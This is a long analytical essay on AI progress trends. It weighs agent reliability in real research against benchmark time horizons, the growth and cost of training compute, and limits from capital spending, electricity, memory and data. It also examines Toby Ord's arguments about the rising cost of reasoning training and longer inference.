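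Agents' success depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents keep failing at certain kinds of work even on short tasks, the overall success rate is unlikely to reach 80% at any task length.

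OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The mix of tasks has probably changed a lot, because each researcher's agents did 11 times as much work in October as in May. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have delegated harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of it.

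### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam lists three objections to his argument: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The objection about the ECI weakens the figure of 26.7 hours, which was converted from ECI points into a time horizon. The result depends heavily on how many points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. At the index's original ratio of 5 points to a doubling, the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra makes the horizon about 11 times longer. At 7 points to a doubling, the same rise makes it only about 5 times longer. METR's own trend also gives a much lower figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February, and doubling that every 89 days gives about 6 hours by 1 September. That would be about 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

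Naam reports similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when he converts the scores of the same models the companies were using. These are fairer comparisons than 133 and 177, but the gap between benchmarks and real work is still very large.

A lead by Anthropic can't explain those two ratios, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models only with other models from the same company. It could explain why METR found such rapid progress at Anthropic while Naam found slow progress elsewhere. Naam replies that outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic is ahead.

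The objection about impossible tasks weakens his claim about growth the most. Benchmark designers try to exclude such tasks, but in real research someone may ask an agent to fix a fault whose cause they have misidentified, or to finish a job without the necessary access. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With the impossible tasks left out of the calculation above, the implied 80% horizon doubles in seven months, from 17 minutes in March to 34 minutes in October, instead of growing by about 30%.

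The 15% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much smaller. But the example shows that the finding of slow growth in the 80% horizon depends on an assumption that is hard to check. The horizon is low even without that assumption, since half an hour is still far below 6 hours. Naam therefore has good evidence that agents are less reliable in real research than benchmarks imply, but weaker evidence that they are improving slowly.

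### Unreliable agents and faster research

METR's conclusion and Naam's can both be roughly right, because an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check each result. The average attempt then saves 83 minutes of work, or about an hour after subtracting the time spent checking. A researcher can also run several agents at once, and at peak times two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four.

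The gain shrinks when mistakes are hard to find. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers complain that work can look finished and still need substantial correction. If checking took 83 minutes, the agent in this example would save nothing. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore a serious obstacle to AI doing research unsupervised, but much less of one to AI assisting human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that such assistance produced most of the speed-up at Anthropic.

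The low level in Naam's data would also fit a delay. If AI's horizon in real work is 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grows equally fast, real work lags benchmarks by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the real-work horizon doubles every five months instead, the gap widens by a factor of 2.3 over two years. Forecasters who assume that success on benchmarks soon carries over to real work would be wrong in both cases, but progress in real work would be slower only in the second.

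The measured rate also depends on which models are counted. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes internal models, which the public ECI record omits. If companies always released models after the same delay, the public index would eventually show the same acceleration. If they began holding models back for longer, because of safety concerns or a voluntary slowdown, the index could flatten while development continued at full speed. The public record since GPT-5 therefore can't rule out METR's finding, but one company's internal data can't establish a doubling across the industry. For the industry, METR's figure of 1.4 is probably a better guide than 1.9, and a true figure near 1 is still possible.

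The most useful new measurements would combine METR's controlled conditions with work as messy as that in OpenAI's data. METR's 20 November update moved in this direction by using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the continuing gains are on verifiable tasks, where Epoch AI had already found an acceleration.

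## Whether cheap training compute is running out

The capability data show no clear slowdown since late 2025, so the case that progress is flattening rests mostly on the claim that cheap training compute is running out. Training compute has become expensive, and its buyers can't keep multiplying their budgets for many more years. But most forecasters don't expect spending growth to fall sharply until 2028, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the largest training runs are still growing at their old pace.

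### What "cheap" meant

For much of the past decade, developers could rent everything they needed to train a frontier model. According to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, cloud companies rent out hundreds or low thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), often within days, for up to tens of millions of dollars. That is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. A developer that had spent $5 million on one model could spend $50 million on the next without waiting for a new data centre or chip factory.

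Chip makers also had factories that could easily switch to AI designs, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. Training compute was therefore "cheap" in the sense that the total bill was tiny compared with the money and chips available. The price of a unit of compute, which is a separate measure, has mostly fallen.

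A single training run still uses a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running at 30% of their peak speed for a year, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest training run with a published estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 0.3% of that total.

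Developers have less room than this suggests, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers probably used less than half. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two leaders quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

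### Diminishing returns as the normal state

The usual scaling law is a power law:

reducible error = a · C^(−α)

C is training compute, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly error falls. Reducible error is the part that more compute can remove. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving this error takes about a million times the compute.

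If compute grows fivefold every year, the error falls by about 8% every year. If a developer instead starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit each year, the first addition cuts the error by 3.4% and the tenth by only 0.5%. Steady gains have therefore always needed exponentially growing compute.

Ability can still improve a lot when error falls only a little. An older report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from computer programming. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, $1 billion would raise the share to about 80% and $1 trillion to 90%. The failure rate falls by 20 to 30% with each tenfold increase in budget, roughly as a power law implies. But the best results had already passed these figures, because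 people had found better ways to use existing models.

### Training compute since GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI reports that the company trained it on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If the chips ran for three months at a third of their peak speed, they performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 25 times as much compute, which works out to growth of roughly fourfold a year. That is at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend since 2020, which runs from fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's central estimate is fivefold, and its *Trends in AI* still gave that figure in November 2026.

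This growth came from using more chips, using better chips and training for longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. A developer can't extend its runs indefinitely, since a rival that starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

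Data on training compute are sparse after early 2025 because developers of closed models have published so little. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no published estimate confirms such a run. GPT-5 appears to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Neither fact shows how large the biggest current runs are.

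When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether returns to compute have fallen, because they are based on an assumed relationship between compute and scores.

Developers' total computing capacity is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

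Growth in the world's supply of AI computing power has slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. But the slowdown came too early to fit the argument that AI progress is flattening, because capabilities began improving faster soon afterwards. This was partly because leading developers took a growing share of the supply, which they can't do forever.

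### What continued growth would cost

Training costs grow more slowly than training compute because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The table shows how the cost of a $1 billion training run would grow if compute increased fivefold a year, using both that estimate and a more cautious 40% a year.

| Years from now | Compute, relative to today | Cost if chips improve 1.4-fold a year | Cost if chips improve 1.49-fold a year |
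|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 5 | $3.6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2 | 25 | $13 billion | $11 billion |
| 3 | 125 | $46 billion | $38 billion |
| 4 | 625 | $163 billion | $127 billion |

Epoch AI's interval implies a figure between about $80 billion and $180 billion after four years. The estimate uses chips' peak speeds, so real improvements could be larger or smaller. It also averages over an uneven period, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

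A $160 billion run would cost more than three times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to about $2 trillion. Final training runs are also only part of a developer's compute spending. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve its products, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments.

That division gives developers some flexibility. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they could keep training compute growing fivefold for another one to two years by moving chips from other work to training, even if their total compute grew more slowly. This can hide a slowdown for a while, but it takes compute away from experiments and customers.

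Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the available supply of compute, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending would already be about $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI considers such increases feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But it sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, and they could keep training new models with the chips they had.

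### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's 2025 essay argues that compute growth will slow before investors reach the limit of what they can afford. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once because the returns are so uncertain. They prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and to see what each step earns before they fund the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see what they earn.

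| Investment in compute | Main thing to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

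Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation gave OpenAI a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for longer lead times pushed that back to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the essay's closing caveat, Epoch AI uses 8 months for each tenfold increase rather than a year, and says 4 months is plausible.

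So far, growth has been faster than the essay predicted. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, which exceeds the 2.2-fold pace from which Epoch AI had projected a slowdown. The essay predicted that Meta's Hyperion data centre would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, close to the low end of the range in the table.

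These are early results. Companies can still expand by building data centres and buying a larger share of existing chip production. The longest delays begin when they need new chip factories, which take more than two years to build.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

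Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. λ sets the returns to experiments, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

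If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation eventually makes algorithms improve at λ/β times that rate. Training and experimental compute usually grow together, and both total research compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

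They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. The horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

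For their forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from 2 years to 7.

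The dates already look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and doubling every 89 days from there would bring a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, in early 2027. The assumption that past growth was steady is also questionable. Time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024, while Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Either research compute grew faster than this estimate suggests, or something else contributed to the faster progress. The model's prediction that slower compute growth would slow progress is still reasonable, but it is doubtful that the two are exactly proportional.

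### Money, electricity, memory and text

**Capital spending** has not yet become a limit on training. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year and expect to spend more in 2027.

The same four companies and Oracle had capital spending of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. They have little room left to pay for further growth out of earnings, so it will depend more on borrowing, selling shares or running down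 reserves.

Lenders have become more cautious, especially towards smaller companies. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18% in late November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Customers seemed more committed. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that none of 180 technology executives at large US companies, surveyed from May to July, planned to cut their AI budgets.

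Forecasts for the next two years vary widely. Those in the table come from *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* (CNA, 2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (CNR, China, 2026) and *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓* (聯合新聞網, Taiwan, 2026). The forecasters count different sets of companies, so their dollar totals are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | Nearly $1.4 trillion, almost double 2026 | Quarterly spending close to flat by early in the year |
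| TrendForce, nine cloud companies | $1.46 trillion, up about 55% | Nearly $1.67 trillion, up about 14% |
| Goldman Sachs, largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion, up 50% | |
| Entext | Up about 25% | |
| Morgan Stanley, cloud companies | | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | | AI investment falls by about 10% |

Based on TrendForce's figures, the compute that companies buy would grow roughly 2.3-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, compared with 2.5-fold now, if chips improve 1.49-fold a year and take a constant share of spending. That would be a clear slowdown in the growth of one input to AI progress, and it could affect new models from 2028 or 2029. But this is a forecast, and analysts can be wrong about spending, just as the International Energy Agency was about solar power.

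Any limit from **electricity** is expected mainly in the future. J.P. Morgan forecasts 151 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI alone hopes to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Yet the largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. TrendForce reports that suppliers expect delays to US data centres from 2028, partly because of tougher state rules, with some possible in late 2027.

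In October Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion, about 3%, because capacity it was due to receive from other companies was delayed. The announcement doesn't establish whether electricity, construction or equipment caused the delays, so it is weak evidence that power is slowing training.

**Memory chips** are already scarce. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production capacity for DRAM, or standard working memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Higher memory prices are reducing demand for personal computers, and TrendForce also reports shortages of GPUs, processors and the boards that carry chips. Once AI uses 69% of DRAM capacity, taking the rest from other uses could increase its supply by at most 45%. Any further growth would require manufacturers to expand capacity.

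This scarcity raises the cost of compute and probably delays some of it. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI, and even four-year-old H100s became more expensive to rent. But developers can protect their most important training runs by limiting customers' use, which Anthropic and others have done, so it is uncertain whether the memory shortage is also slowing frontier training.

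The supply of high-quality text limits how much a developer gains from extra compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, the most efficient way to use ten times the compute is to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. If compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows about 25-fold in four years.

Extra compute can help less when the amount of training text doesn't grow with it, as the Llama 3.1 models show. Meta trained all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, and the gains from extra compute shrank at the top of that range. When Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for the fixed amount of text, a straight line fitted better. A shortage of text would make further pretraining less worthwhile in the same way, and the AI100 panel believes that new high-quality data is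 already running short. The shortage probably already affects pretraining, but it is less clear that it slows AI progress overall, since METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that data would stop progress in the next 12 months.

### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares several estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain at about threefold, and Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. The model by Whitfill and colleagues implies 3.5-fold, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the evidence is weaker than the close agreement among the central estimates suggests.

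If algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute, flat spending on training would slow AI progress but come nowhere near stopping it. But Kwa and colleagues expected more investment in algorithms to offset only part of a compute slowdown. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that find and test better algorithms. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, flat spending would slow AI progress much more. The table shows both cases, using the relationship measured on the Llama and Qwen models and assuming that chips still improve 1.49-fold a year.

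| Scenario | Growth in training compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 7 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 12 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 27 months |

The answer depends on how far researchers' work can replace experimental compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers made little difference. But they assumed that research staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. AI systems that do research could add labour far faster than that, which would make the middle row more accurate. These systems would compete with experiments and training for chips, though.

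## The cost of gains from reasoning training and longer thinking

Developers can also get more from their compute by changing how they use it. From late 2024 they put a growing share into reasoning training and into inference for longer thinking. Both raised scores quickly, but developers may not be able to repeat those gains. Multiplying the budget for reasoning training was cheap only while that budget was tiny, and longer thinking raises the cost of each use of the model. Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that these gains are becoming expensive. The price evidence supports much of his argument about cost, but it doesn't establish that capability will stall.

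### Two new uses for compute

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The scores rose with more reasoning training in one chart and with longer thinking before answering in the other. In both, each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of points.

A developer pays only once to train a model, but pays for its reasoning every time it answers. The model writes out this reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chain of reasoning thirty times as long costs roughly thirty times as much.

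In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, from October 2025, Ord estimated how much reasoning training and longer thinking had each contributed. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it was built from. He used Epoch AI's data to work out what the reasoning model would have scored if it had written only as many tokens as the older one. He attributed the gain up to that score to training and the rest to longer thinking.

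| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier split the gain about evenly between training and longer thinking, by testing the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so they credited some of the benefit of longer answers to training. Ord's method avoids this problem, but it covers only one pair of models. Training was still important under his split, because it taught the model to make use of such long chains of reasoning.

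### Ord's exchange rate

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

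RL multiple = (inference multiple)²

By this rule, matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as much RL training, and matching the gain from three times as much thinking takes about ten times as much. Converting the scores to log-odds also gives a ratio of about two, so the ratio isn't a side effect of scores being squeezed near 0 and 100%.

Ord checked the rule against other charts. Longer thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on a version of AIME, and several OpenAI models' scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, at about the same rate as o1's. A chart from the launch of o3 showed the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1 and needed a third as many tokens to match o1's scores.

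GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord inferred that figure from the rule, so the comparison isn't an independent check. Newer models may also have been built on better base models or trained with better methods. If so, comparisons between generations make RL compute look more effective than it is.

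The charts can't show how long the gains will continue. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay for Forethought, Ord notes that a straight line means logarithmic returns when each step along the compute axis multiplies compute by the same factor. He adds that such lines turn out to be the middle of an S-curve when the chart covers a wider range.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites two estimates that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference, which under his rule means a million times as much RL. This is his least certain figure. One estimate comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, but the version of their model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* trades training compute for inference compute one for one. A step of GPT size would then take 100 times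 as much inference and 10,000 times as much RL, which would still be far too expensive for any developer today.

### Where cheap growth ends

Reasoning training has still been good value, because it cost so little at first. In the table, the assumed amount of pretraining stays fixed while the amount of reasoning training grows tenfold at each step.

| Reasoning training relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in the total from the last step |
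|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

By Ord's rule, each step helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long, but the first step adds 9% to the cost of training and the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

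Within a month, he revised his view of how much more RL could improve reasoning. In his October essay, he allowed for another jump in reasoning ability from ten times as much RL. In his November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much. The revised view is compatible with his later forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027, whereas Ge and colleagues had dated the turn in reasoning ability to June 2026.

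Going beyond those jumps would require absurd amounts of hardware and electricity, according to the preprint. Ord estimates that developers had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Training the model would then use five years of the world's electricity production.

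### How little each attempt teaches

The returns may be poor because a model learns little from each attempt. Ord explains this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token and immediately sees the correct one. With about 100,000 possible tokens, the answer carries at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits once the model predicts text well.

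In reasoning training, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 at 99%. Training a fairly reliable model to be even more reliable is therefore especially slow.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each AIME problem, depending on the version. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model receives at most 1 bit of information from the whole attempt, about 30,000 times less per token than late in pretraining. Ord guesses that the longer tasks METR gives to agents take a million tokens per attempt, which would widen the gap to a factor of about 3 million.

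Ord adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it learns. Developers can reward partial success, and a bit of information about whether a plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an online comment. The success of reasoning models shows that the ratio doesn't directly measure a loss of capability.

Ord guesses that the loss shows up as narrower learning. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, while RL teaches the tasks that developers choose. Gains on those tasks would then reveal less about a model's other abilities than they did in the GPT-4 era. This resembles Ruthenis's prediction about reasoning training, and the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 is weak evidence for it.

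### Claims about cost and claims about capability

Several of Ord's claims are only about cost. He argues that most of the early gains came from longer thinking, that each use therefore costs more, and that further RL will soon multiply training budgets. All of these could be true while scores keep rising on benchmarks that don't account for cost, such as METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Higher costs would slow the rise in those scores only once developers could no longer afford them.

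Ord also expects RL to produce narrower gains, and writes that developers may be "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". If he is right, progress should eventually slow even for developers with plenty of money, unless they find better methods.

Models trained this way kept improving through 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games without giving them instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic also claims that Opus 5 performs about as well as before with 26% fewer steps on average. If so, that gain did not come from longer thinking.

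These results count against the view that gains from reasoning training had run out in 2025. They count less strongly against Ord's view, since he had allowed for up to 100 times more RL. A harder test of his view will come when reasoning training costs several times as much as pretraining, but developers publish too little for outsiders to tell when that happens.

### Better methods and larger tasks

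Epoch AI responded to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agreed that longer thinking is often cheaper than more RL for improving on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work for longer. But it doubted the 10,000-fold figure because Ord had read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's preprint had already partly addressed this by citing a version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, though the small number of points is still a weakness.

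Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better methods can reduce the amount of RL needed to match the gain from longer thinking. It cites research in which a newer form of RL improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO, an earlier method. If frontier developers doubled their slope, matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times. That research used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over. But OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was such a small part of training costs, so the early charts probably understate what is now possible.

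*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that AI can cost more per task without becoming more expensive relative to human labour. Suppose one model does an hour-long job for $5 that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $50 that would cost $1,000. Both cost 5% as much as a person. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. A commenter on another version of the post, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons. If it does, AI is becoming more expensive relative to people.

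### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI also argues that the extra cost of longer thinking is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. The cost fell about threefold, entirely because GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens, since each one must have cost nearly three times as much.

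A larger dataset gives similar rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

where price is the cost of running the benchmark, logit(score) is the log-odds of the score and t is the date. β2 is the yearly change in the log of the price for a given score. Their main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

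| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a price increase. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which suggests that new abilities get cheaper much faster than older ones.

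Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The questions in these tests did not get longer, so Redwood's point about larger tasks can't explain the rise. Gundlach and colleagues show how records can become more expensive while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

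They also measured how much slower progress looks when cost is held constant. In their main sample, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. Roughly half the progress on that benchmark was therefore associated with higher spending. On AIME, holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2.

This seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer thinking accounted for 92% of the gain on the same AIME benchmark. But Ord compared two models released a few months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models for a year and a half. In their data, extra spending at any one date improves AIME scores more than GPQA scores, as Ord would expect. The cost of reaching a given AIME score then fell so quickly that a model costing $0.10 to test could match the score of a model that had cost $1 to test about three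 months earlier.

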